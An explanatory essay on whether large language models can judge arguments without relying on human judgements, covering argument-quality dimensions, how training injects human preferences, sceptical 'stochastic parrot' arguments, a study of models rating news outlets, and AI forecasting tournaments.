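# Can large language models evaluate arguments without human judgements?

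## What would it be to judge an argument without human judgements?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People also use the models to assess work, for example to mark essays, comment on scientific papers or pick the better of two answers. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and the rating, ranking or judgement it gives is called its verdict.

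Researchers disagree about what a model does when it judges an argument. Sceptics hold that it only produces text resembling evaluations people have already written, and does not evaluate the evidence itself. Others hold that it assesses the argument, at least in part. The dispute is hard to settle as people usually put it, because "without human judgements" can mean at least four things, and a model can reach a good verdict in at least four ways.

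Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Alice puts forward utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Bob could reply that consequences cannot be all that matters, citing the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which people's reactions to sacrificing one person to save five depend on how the death comes about. Or he could reply that utilitarianism has difficulty handling infinite amounts of welfare, since adding to an infinite total leaves it no larger. We could then give a language model Alice's statement and both replies, and ask which objection is better.

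Cooper and colleagues think one can say quite a lot about the replies even though nobody has established whether utilitarianism is true. In their view, both objections are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them. If she limits her theory to finite cases, the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant. If she has already discussed how counterintuitive her theory can be, a bare version of the trolley objection is weak. They also think the trolley objection is more central and the infinity objection is harder to argue with. They call questions like Alice's "conceptual", meaning that people can make progress on them by debating arguments, but nobody has realistic access to a ground truth (an answer that a proof, a measurement or later events would fix, whatever anyone's opinion) and no method of settling them is widely accepted. Their evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions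 is informal. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but the two sides often agree on which arguments are important.

### Better in what sense?

"Better" is ambiguous. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets of rated arguments, sets out the usual division into logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. An argument has logical quality, or cogency, if its premises deserve belief, bear on the conclusion and together give it enough support. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is whether the argument persuades its intended audience, which depends partly on tone, ordering and emotional appeal. Bob's infinity objection might be highly cogent but fail to persuade a public meeting. Dialectical quality is the argument's contribution to the wider discussion, which depends on whether it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience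 can accept and whether it answers the counterarguments. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), language models compare pairs of arguments on each of these three dimensions.

Judging rhetorical quality without human judgements hardly makes sense, because effectiveness is a matter of how people react. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, give the example of a claim, made against censoring *Huckleberry Finn*, that Twain captured everyday Midwestern speech. The claim is plainly relevant, but whether it persuades may depend heavily on the reader. A model that rates effectiveness well is good at predicting how audiences react. Whether premises support a conclusion seems to depend more on how the statements themselves are related, so the sceptical claim matters most there.

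Argument strength here means how well an argument supports its conclusion or defeats its target, not whether the conclusion is true. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) instructs raters to ask whether the reasons, "assuming they are true", are sufficient to draw the conclusion. The premises of "all metals sink in water; sodium is a metal; so sodium sinks" would establish the conclusion if they were true, but sodium floats. "Sodium floats because it has a short name" has a true conclusion, but the reason does not support it. A model that merely knew the facts about sodium could mark down the first argument and accept the second.

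Human ratings are unreliable even for these narrower questions. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts scored online posts on 15 dimensions of quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* denies that argument quality has any single ground truth. That seems too strong for the sodium arguments and about right for emotional appeal, with Bob's objections somewhere in between.

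### How human judgements get into a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its first and longest phase of training is pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers after each error. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and code for every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, scientific documents and code.

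Text on that scale is full of people evaluating arguments, in book reviews, forum quarrels and papers that rebut other papers. Human judgement can also enter through the choice of text, before anyone trains the model to answer questions. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a filter that sorts web pages by quality. For one version, the examples of high-quality text included the answers that readers voted highest on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

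Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. In the classic form of preference tuning, which follows, people mark the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. Each mark is a human label, a person's judgement on a particular item. In the last stage, developers reward the model for answers that pass some check, which can be automatic for mathematics and code.

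Developers can do preference tuning without asking people to compare each pair of answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues labelled answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as "preferred" and answers from a far smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, as "rejected". On a set of benchmarks, this raised a development model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas training it to imitate the large model's answers lowered the score to 64.5. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that ranking answers by the size of the model that wrote them worked about as well as using preference labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, except on one benchmark. These benchmarks mostly test mathematics, code and knowledge, so the results don't show that a model learns to judge arguments this way.

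Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with web pages from the Common Crawl archive, synthetic data from other models, and preference data for reinforcement learning. Chats that users rated with thumbs buttons may also be included. Anthropic does not specify how much of the preference data came from people. Anthropic (2026) gives a similar outline for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, listing pretraining, then "substantial post-training", on a mix that includes user data and synthetic data.

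### Four readings of "without human judgements"

On the weakest reading, a model judges an argument without human judgements if no person has judged that particular argument. Any current model can meet this condition, since anyone can write a new argument and submit it before showing it to anyone else. But novelty comes in degrees. Bob's infinity objection, reworded, is still an old objection that people have already written about.

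A more demanding reading is that no human labels taught the model to judge. A model that has only been pretrained comes close, though human votes may have been used to filter its training text. Olmo 3 also comes closer than one might expect, because of how its developers built the preference pairs. But its reward for open-ended chat was a score from an LLM judge, again Qwen3 32B, so any human labels that shaped Qwen's verdicts also influenced Olmo indirectly. Current models can satisfy this reading in the narrow sense that nobody labelled anything for them. Probably no widely used assistant satisfies it in the wider sense that human labels had not even an indirect influence on its judgement.

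One could also require that the training text contain no human evaluations. No general-purpose language model meets this requirement, and it is hard to see how one could. A developer would have to remove every review, marked essay and forum reply that opens with "that doesn't follow", and the remaining arguments would still reflect what their writers found convincing. Failing to meet the requirement proves little by itself, because philosophy students also learn to judge arguments from textbooks full of other people's assessments, and we don't usually conclude that they can only repeat them.

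On the remaining reading, the experimenter uses no human ratings to check the result. A proof can confirm a verdict on a mathematical argument, and events can confirm a forecast, but for Alice and Bob nobody has a substitute for people's opinions. Cooper and colleagues score models by comparing their ratings with those of human experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise reports how well models' ratings correlate with experts' on LMCA, a collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 positions from the safety organisation Redwood Research. A model that judged conceptual arguments better than the experts could therefore score lower for it. Models can also influence the human ratings. Emery Cooper, who rated almost all of the critiques in the 2025 dataset, went back over her largest disagreements with the strongest model-based raters.

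### Four ways to arrive at a good verdict

The readings concern where a model's ability came from and how anyone checks it, not what produces the verdict. Suppose the model prefers the trolley objection and the experts agree.

The model may have repeated a ranking from its training data, since philosophers have written about both objections for decades. Researchers call it contamination when a test item or its answer was in the training data. Redwood Research shares LMCA only on request, which should lower that risk.

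The judge may have relied on surface cues such as length or style, which often accompany quality but don't make an argument good. Cooper and colleagues warn of this risk in their own dataset. Long critiques written by the team are almost always strong, and model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well by recognising the team's prose and ignoring the arguments.

Or it may have averaged many people's opinions. This explanation is more powerful than it sounds. Suppose k people answer a question x, and person i gives answer y with probability pᵢ(y | x). A model that imitates all of them perfectly learns the mixture

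p(y | x) = (1/k) · [p₁(y | x) + … + pₖ(y | x)].

If the model samples answers in these proportions, its average score cannot beat the best person's. But developers can lower a setting called "temperature" to make the model favour its most likely answer more strongly. Near zero, the model always gives that answer, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) prove amounts to a majority vote. They trained one small model on chess games between players rated up to 1000 and another on games between players rated up to 1300. At low temperature, both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in the data.

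Suppose everyone picks the better objection 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The model at low temperature then picks it every time. If instead 60 per cent of people share one misconception and prefer the worse objection, the model picks the worse one every time. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the favourable case in a simulation, where a model that learned from 100 artificial experts, each right about a fifth of the facts, answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. They add that non-experts' errors are rarely independent in reality. A model can still do well if experts write more about what they know, because more of the text on each topic then comes from people who understand it. They treat separately the case where a model combines facts that no single expert held together, which "averaging" no longer seems to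 describe.

The last possibility is that the process is sensitive to how well the premises support the conclusion, so the verdict changes when that support changes but not when only the wording changes. A model could have learned this sensitivity entirely from human evaluations, so it could depend on human judgements under most of the four readings and still judge Bob's objections on their merits.

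The table shows what each explanation predicts if none of the others apply. Each row includes a test that distinguishes one explanation from the rest.

| Test | Retrieval | Surface cues | Averaging | Sensitivity to premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use arguments with no close match in the training text | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy holds while style still tracks quality | Accuracy holds where people have views on similar arguments | Accuracy holds |
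| Polish the prose of the weaker objection, leaving its content alone | Same verdict, if the objection is still recognisable | Verdict shifts towards it | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Compare topics where people err independently with topics where they share an error | No better than the stored source on either | Depends on style on both | Beats individuals on the former, repeats the shared error on the latter | Can be right on both |
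| Add one clause in which Alice limits her theory to finite cases | Old verdict on the infinity objection | Old verdict | The usual opinion of the objection | The objection drops sharply |

Real results will seldom be this clean, because each explanation can be partly true and several can be true at once. A model might follow the premises of a short argument but judge a long one by its length. Averaging becomes hard to separate from the use of cues once a model gives more weight to sources that tend to be right, and a source's track record is sometimes legitimate evidence. Which explanation fits may also depend heavily on whether the model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer. Many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem correctly without having followed the proof, and a model that answers immediately is probably often in a similar position. Its answer may rest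 on what reliable sources wrote, even if it understands the statement and could give some reasons afterwards. Reasons written before the verdict are more likely to have produced it, though they can also play no part in it.

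## Why think that models only reproduce past evaluations?

The sceptical claim grew out of an older argument about meaning. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (the words and their arrangement) cannot learn meaning. A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random).

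The phrase has since changed meaning. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that it was shorthand for a wide critique, which covered model size, the origins of training data and the harms of synthetic text as well as the claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* explains the phrase as "random sampling from the training data", which misdescribes the technology. A model samples from a probability distribution that it learned from the data, and that distribution also covers sentences nobody has written. Bender, Bergstrom and West (2025) are more careful in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, where they say that language models model the distribution of word forms in text, not the information people get from reading it.

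An article in Scientific American argues that a model cannot tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one "except by analogy to prior linguistic patterns". On this view, a model that prefers Bob's trolley objection has predicted how people usually continue a passage of that kind, without weighing the two objections.

### Text as a random walk

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, develop the claim furthest. They picture the model's vocabulary as a graph, a network in which each token is a point and arrows between points carry probabilities. After t tokens the context is cₜ = (w₁, …, wₜ). The model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability and draws the next one:

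wₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | cₜ).

It then adds that token to the context and repeats the step, so an answer is a path through the graph. Settings such as temperature change how much the path varies, but in their view no setting introduces an aim connected with truth or validity, and an apparent conclusion is just the point where the path stopped. Paths drift towards certain phrases and framings because these are common. The same process produces true and false statements, and a true one appears only when the probabilities happen to match the facts, or when something external, such as a retrieved document, constrains them. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, which "sharpens likelihood, not validity".

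The trouble with this picture is that it fits almost any program. Take a deterministic program with finitely many states, and let f be the rule that takes it from one state to the next. Define

P(s′ | s) = 1 if s′ = f(s), and 0 otherwise.

The program is now a random walk in which each state has only one possible next state. Pocket calculators and programs that check proofs are also such walks, but nobody concludes that a calculator doesn't add. If the program also makes random choices, the only difference is that some of the probabilities fall between 0 and 1. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), who are also sceptics, concede a similar point when they note that whether a process counts as random can depend on how one describes it. If Jones tosses a coin each morning and wears a suit only when it lands heads, his clothes look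 random to the neighbours but are fully predictable to anyone who saw the coin.

The random-walk picture also doesn't explain how a language model computes its probabilities. The next token depends on the whole context, not just on the last token, so each point of the graph has to be a whole context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. Training text covers almost none of them, and the model has to compute probabilities for the rest. For example, a prompt in which Alice limits her theory to finite cases and a prompt in which she doesn't are two different points, and the picture allows any verdict after either.

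Sceptics can reasonably reply that engineers chose the calculator's transitions to match arithmetic and built the proof checker to accept only steps that a rule of logic permits, while a language model got its transitions by fitting text. The argument then depends on how the model's probabilities were fixed, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that truth and validity played no part in that. This is a better argument than the one from the random walk, and it doesn't depend on the graph.

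### Seven differences and "epistemia"

The same authors divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with a step in a language model. They find a "fault line" between the two at every stage.

| Difference | Human judgement | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Starts from perception and social contact | Starts from text alone |
| Parsing | Organises a situation into objects, people and intentions | Cuts a string into tokens |
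| Experience | Uses memories of events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Uses statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Has emotions and goals that give it direction | Has no aims of its own |
| Causality | Reasons with causal models and counterfactuals | Relies on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Monitors its own uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an output |
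| Value | Expresses identity and moral commitments, with something at stake | Predicts tokens, with nothing at stake |

Some of these differences matter more than others to whether a model can judge an argument. A human reader also gets Alice's theory and Bob's objections as text, so a model's lack of eyes and ears seems a small handicap there. It is a larger one with sarcasm or a veiled threat, which are the paper's examples. Having nothing at stake may disqualify a model from being a judge in some fuller sense, a philosophical question discussed later, but it doesn't obviously stop a model from detecting that a premise is irrelevant. Parsing could matter more than it seems to, because the paper reports that splitting words into fragments can lead models to mishandle the prefixes and suffixes that mark negation. A judge that misread "insufficient" would make serious mistakes.

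Causality and metacognition matter most. If models used only surface correlations, they would miss what follows when someone changes a premise. The authors cite experiments in which performance fell substantially when models had to reason about unseen or hypothetical causal relationships. This suggests that models rely heavily on familiar associations, though not that they use nothing else. Their claim about metacognition is that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." But a model that must produce tokens can still produce "the evidence doesn't settle this". They reply that such a sentence is a linguistic construction, not a sign of an internal measure of confidence. One could test this by checking whether the model writes such sentences more often when it would otherwise be wrong.

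They call the overall condition "epistemia", in which linguistic plausibility takes the place of assessing whether something deserves belief. The user has the feeling of knowing without having judged. In their account, epistemia doesn't depend on error rates and persists even when every answer is accurate.

This argument combines a claim about users with a claim about models. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis also gets a conclusion without doing the work of reaching it, but the doctor may still have done that work. So the claim about users could be true, and the worry about them justified, even if the models evaluate evidence well.

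They also propose tests that look at how a system reaches a judgement as well as at the judgement itself. Researchers would check whether the system expresses uncertainty or declines to answer when it should, whether its conclusions change when someone intervenes on a cause, and whether those conclusions hold up when the usual correlations break. These are sensible tests, and some of the experiments that alter the evidence given to a model resemble them. But they fit awkwardly with the paper's broader claim that epistemia follows from the architecture and that neither higher scores nor more convincing behaviour would remove it. The tests can show whether models evaluate only if a pass would count as evidence that they do, and in that case the architecture alone doesn't settle the matter.

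### Explanations that only look like inferences

Floridi and colleagues make the sceptical case about abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. For example, you come home to a wet lawn and suppose that it rained. In the closely related "inference to the best explanation", you compare several hypotheses and tentatively accept the one that would best explain the evidence. If you found footprints by the window and your laptop missing, you would suspect a burglary rather than a friend who borrowed the laptop and left through the window, but you would change your mind if the friend wrote to apologise.

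They argue that language models have a stochastic core and an abductive appearance. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thickened engine oil, then call the battery the most likely cause. A mechanic would answer similarly. On their account, the model has learned from many explanations of car trouble that end by naming the most likely cause, and it reproduces that pattern. It generates candidate explanations but doesn't test them against the world.

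They answer five objections. One is that comparing models with human reasoners is misguided from the start. They reply that they intend only an analogy, but a systematic one, because the training text is full of people's explanations. An opposite objection is that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that a student who has seen enough worked solutions can also solve a new problem in the same format, but if the problem has a twist, people adapt where the model may fail. They cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless explicitly asked for a critique. Those models are several generations old, and the result also counts partly against their view, since it suggests the models could sometimes find the fallacy when prompted to look.

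Another objector doubts that a system without common sense could resemble an abductive reasoner. Floridi and colleagues answer that text contains so many statements linking smoke with fire, or pushing with falling, that these associations are often enough to mimic causal reasoning. They also address the objection that the outputs are too incoherent for the comparison, replying that quality depends on the model and the prompt, and that better models are only better at imitating. They add that the GPT series has gained nothing extraordinary between versions apart from scale and broader data. That account omits reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, which changed what training rewards.

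The last objection is that their analysis covers only models that complete text token by token. They accept this limit, and note that GPT-5.1 works this way even when it first writes hidden reasoning. If a future model came with an "abduction engine", they say, this would confirm that current ones lack abduction. With these replies, they leave little that could count against their thesis, because they treat improvement as better imitation and a new component as proof that earlier models lacked abduction. Experiments can still refute their prediction that models fail on unfamiliar twists.

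Being statistical can't be what disqualifies a model here. Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network, a program that computes probabilities of causes from observed effects, in effect performs inference to the best explanation when it picks out the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. The formula behind such programs compares two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ in the light of evidence e:

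P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

Suppose a weak battery is at first twice as likely as thick oil, and dim headlights are four times as likely with a weak battery as with thick oil. Seeing dim headlights then raises the odds for the battery from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1. Floridi and colleagues object that a language model's probabilities are about tokens, whereas these are about hypotheses. But when someone asks a model to answer "battery" or "oil", the probability of each word can rise or fall as clues arrive. Experiments would have to show whether it changes roughly as the formula requires across many unfamiliar cases. If it did, it would be hard to say why the network weighs evidence and the language model doesn't.

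### How six models rated 2,286 news outlets

In the best-known experiment supporting the sceptical claim, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations whose staff rate news sites by explicit rules. They downloaded the homepages of English-language outlets, stripped out the code and menus, and kept 2,286 outlets that all the models had successfully rated. NewsGuard called 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

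The six models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and the older Llama 3.1 405B. Each model received one homepage at a time, with no examples and no definition of "reliable", and returned a rating, a political label and several sets of keywords. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so randomness in choosing tokens had almost no effect on the answers.

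All six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets it considered unreliable. They did worse on those it considered reliable, of which GPT-4o mini called 32 per cent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. For the 916 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models' agreement with it was often above 90 per cent on outlets of low or high credibility. The models differed on outlets of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of these unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77 per cent, while Gemini split them more evenly. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models depend on clear-cut textual cues and struggle without them. That is plausible, but there is no correct way to rate an outlet of medium credibility as either reliable or unreliable, and NewsGuard's criteria include ownership and corrections policies that a homepage may not show.

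The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues measured this by drawing 40 outlets from each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels, and repeating the draw 10,000 times. They think the training text probably mixes extremist rhetoric with misinformation, so that the models reject legitimate conservative outlets for sharing vocabulary with conspiracy sites, rather than out of partisanship. If so, the models are relying on a surface cue. But a careful assessor with too little evidence could make the same error by judging an outlet on how often outlets of its kind are unreliable, which is unfair to the reliable ones.

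The most telling result came when the researchers gave the models only an outlet's web address, without its homepage. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, so the page added almost nothing to its overall score. This is good evidence that a model can reach most of its verdicts on outlets by recalling their reputation or taking hints from their names. It doesn't show that a model ignores the page when it has one, and Gemini's improvement suggests that it made some use of the page. Reputation is also legitimate evidence about a news source. It has much less bearing on whether Bob's premises support his conclusion, so the result applies only partly to arguments.

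Loru and colleagues then gave people and a model the same procedure. They recruited 50 native Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each and decided whether the site was reliable. In a chain of programs running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one program chose the criteria, others fetched pages and rated the site on each criterion, and the last gave the overall verdict. The comparison covered 27 of the 37 sites the participants rated, because the others blocked automatic downloads.

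The Gemini system identified all the unreliable sites but also rejected many reliable ones, including 77 per cent of those the participants trusted. The participants' ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Factual accuracy was the top criterion for both the model and the participants. After that, the model gave more weight to transparency about ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, while the participants gave more weight to emotional language and professional writing.

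Loru and colleagues say that the shared first choice "likely reflects deliberative reasoning" in people but comes from lexical associations in models. The experiment doesn't support that contrast. On its measures, the people relied more on style and agreed less with the experts than the models did, a pattern one might well have expected from the models instead.

### What the keywords can and cannot show

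The claim about lexical associations depends mainly on the keywords. Each model listed words that explained its rating, words from the homepage that it labelled decisive, and words that summarised the content. For reliable outlets, the explanatory words referred to neutrality, transparency and factual reporting. For unreliable ones, they included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias", and the words labelled decisive included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" as a mark of reliability. The researchers also gave each keyword a political score from −1 (left) to 1 (right) by averaging the scores of the outlets it described. They found right-leaning words mostly among the unreliable outlets.

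At least three processes would produce this pattern. The model might lower the outlet's rating because of the phrase "deep state". It might identify the outlet, rate it by its reputation, and then list words that justify the rating. Or it might detect that the headlines make unsupported claims and write "conspiracy" because that is a fair summary. A human expert rating the same sites would probably list much the same words. The keywords are about as likely whether the model evaluates the page or merely associates words with ratings, so by the formula about the car, they should barely change the odds between those two hypotheses.

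In the keyword data, the words that summarised the content overlapped heavily between reliable and unreliable outlets, so topic alone doesn't seem to determine the verdict. In an earlier version of the study with three models, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru and colleagues noted that "politics" was frequent in both groups. The data also suggest which cues to test, though a frequency table can't replace the test itself. A researcher could delete the politicians' names from a homepage, leave the quality of the reporting as it was, and see whether the rating changes. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification of Oncology Trials* (2026) applies that kind of test to reports of cancer trials.

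The paper's abstract says only that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors", but its conclusion says that they operate through such associations "rather than genuine contextual interpretation". Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* (2025) announced the findings under a title with no hedge. The six models were also relatively simple by current standards, and none was trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

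### The argument step by step

Put generally, and without the graph, the sceptics' argument runs as follows.

1. A language model writes its verdict by drawing tokens from a probability distribution.
2. Training made that distribution fit text that people wrote or preferred. It did not make it fit what is true or what follows from what.
3. So the verdict fits what people have written or preferred about similar arguments.
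4. A process that only has to fit such text does not respond to whether these premises support this conclusion.
5. Whatever does not respond to that support does not evaluate the argument.
6. So the model does not evaluate the argument, and its verdict only resembles an evaluation.

Premise 1 is true of the models in wide use. Premise 2 is true of pretraining but less true of post-training. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same internal numbers that store a model's knowledge, so the finished assistant has a different distribution from the text predictor it began as. Where the reward comes from an automatic check, as in mathematics and code, training makes correct answers more probable whether or not people find them convincing. Nobody has such a check for Alice and Bob, and the rewards in cases like theirs come from people's preferences or another model's scores. Lin similarly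 notes that systems that pair a language model with a search program to find new mathematical results work best when explicit criteria can score the candidates. Premise 2 is therefore nearly true for conceptual arguments, unless habits learned from proofs carry over to them.

The step to 3 is harmless if "similar" is broad, but then 3 is not very informative. Nobody has given a verdict on an argument that is really new, so the model has to extend what it learned, and we can no longer predict its verdict just from knowing that it will fit past text. Premise 5 seems right as a minimum requirement. Many sceptics would require more, such as grounding in the world or commitment to the verdict, and could then reach the conclusion without premise 4.

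Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, and here the usual reply is that a training objective doesn't determine the mechanism that meets it. Pretraining minimises the average of

−log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Anything that lowers the penalty will do. Suppose the training text contains many short arguments, all new, half of them valid, and each followed by a correct verdict of "valid" or "invalid". A model that can only guess pays 1 bit per verdict, the cost of calling a coin toss. A model with some internal procedure that checks validity and is right 95 per cent of the time can pay about 0.29 bits. Memory is no help with new arguments, so training favours the checking procedure if the model is able to develop one. Fitting text can thus reward exactly the sensitivity that premise 4 rules out.

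Lin replies more broadly that the pretraining objective doesn't limit what a finished system can do. One example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This shows that a model trained to predict the next token can run a useful system, but it is weak evidence about judgement because the databases supplied the facts. Lin doesn't claim to have settled whether models genuinely reason.

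Sceptics can accept all this and reply that the example above relies on correct labels. If the labels instead reflected what people usually write, training would reward the model for predicting the usual opinion, including its errors. If most writers accept a fallacy they like, a model that accepts it too receives a lower penalty. Training therefore rewards sensitivity to validity only where the writers were sensitive to it, and nothing in how the model generates text identifies where they weren't. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say something similar when they deny that the process has any internal feature separating true continuations from false ones. The same reply applies to the calculator. We can inspect its design and see why its transitions match addition, but nobody can yet do that for a language model evaluating an argument about utilitarianism.

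This is the sceptics' best argument, and it shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who says that a model evaluated Bob's objection needs better grounds than a sensible-looking verdict. But the argument shows only that training does not guarantee sensitivity to an argument's premises, while premise 4 says that models lack this sensitivity. To establish premise 4, sceptics would have to show that verdicts stay the same when the support for a conclusion changes, or that they follow popular opinion where it is wrong. The claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false is also about the trained network, and nobody can infer it from the training objective.

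## Can models judge questions nobody had answered when they were trained?

The simplest sceptical explanation of a good verdict is that the model is repeating one from its training text. Researchers can test this directly with questions that nobody had answered when the developers collected that text. The model has no answer to repeat, so if it does better than guessing, it must have reached its answers some other way.

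A sceptic can fall back on a weaker claim, that the model adapts verdicts on similar questions. Suppose it picks out the familiar items x₁, …, xₙ that most resemble a new item x, and takes a weighted average of the verdicts v that people gave on them:

v̂(x) = w₁·v(x₁) + … + wₙ·v(xₙ),

where the weights add up to 1 and are larger for more similar items. This model has no stored verdict on x, but it will be right whenever similar items have similar merits, which is most of the time. If Bob aims his infinity objection at a close relative of utilitarianism, the old assessment carries over.

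An item's unfamiliarity matters less than whether similar, familiar items suggest the wrong answer. The clause in which Alice limits her theory to finite cases barely changes the wording of the exchange, but it defeats the infinity objection. If people judged the objection strong in nine of the ten most similar exchanges, averaging their judgements would give a result near "strong", and a model would have to use the clause in some way to reach a different answer. A model could still do this by adapting earlier human judgements, if its measure of similarity put nearly all the weight on the one exchange with a limiting clause. But measuring similarity that way would involve most of what evaluating the argument requires, which would leave little of the sceptical claim. The test shouldn't require total novelty, because a person who shared no concepts or standards with an argument's author couldn't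 judge the argument either.

### Forecasting events

Future events are the most reliable source of questions without recorded answers. As Epoch AI notes, a model that forecasts an event whose outcome is still unknown cannot have seen that outcome in training. Tests on past events are weaker, even when the events happened after the model's cutoff (the date its training text ends), because information from after the event can leak in. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust several papers in which models beat top human forecasters.

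Early in 2026, 173 AI systems, or "bots", forecast the answers to 297 questions in a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the professionals into one team and the leading bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on the other questions. Metaculus scored the bot team at roughly 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That average corresponds to giving the actual outcomes about 1 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03, which corresponds to about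 18 per cent less. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. The results of a single tournament with so many entrants depend partly on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. But three AIs in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than one, and Preseen's system had already come third in the spring.

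The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the models were compared with people who were no longer taking part. The Institute lists this among its caveats and plans a new round with superforecasters.

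Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raises a problem that matters more for the sceptical claim: even when nobody knows the outcome, a model can have plenty of human opinion about it to draw on. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, which summarises human judgements. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than a program that copied the price would have, and none reliably beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The Metaculus tournament is better evidence because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, though they could still read what journalists and analysts thought. ForecastBench also generates questions automatically from statistics such as share prices. On these, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters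 on a preliminary leaderboard, but the Institute points out that looking up data and working out base rates particularly suits a language model.

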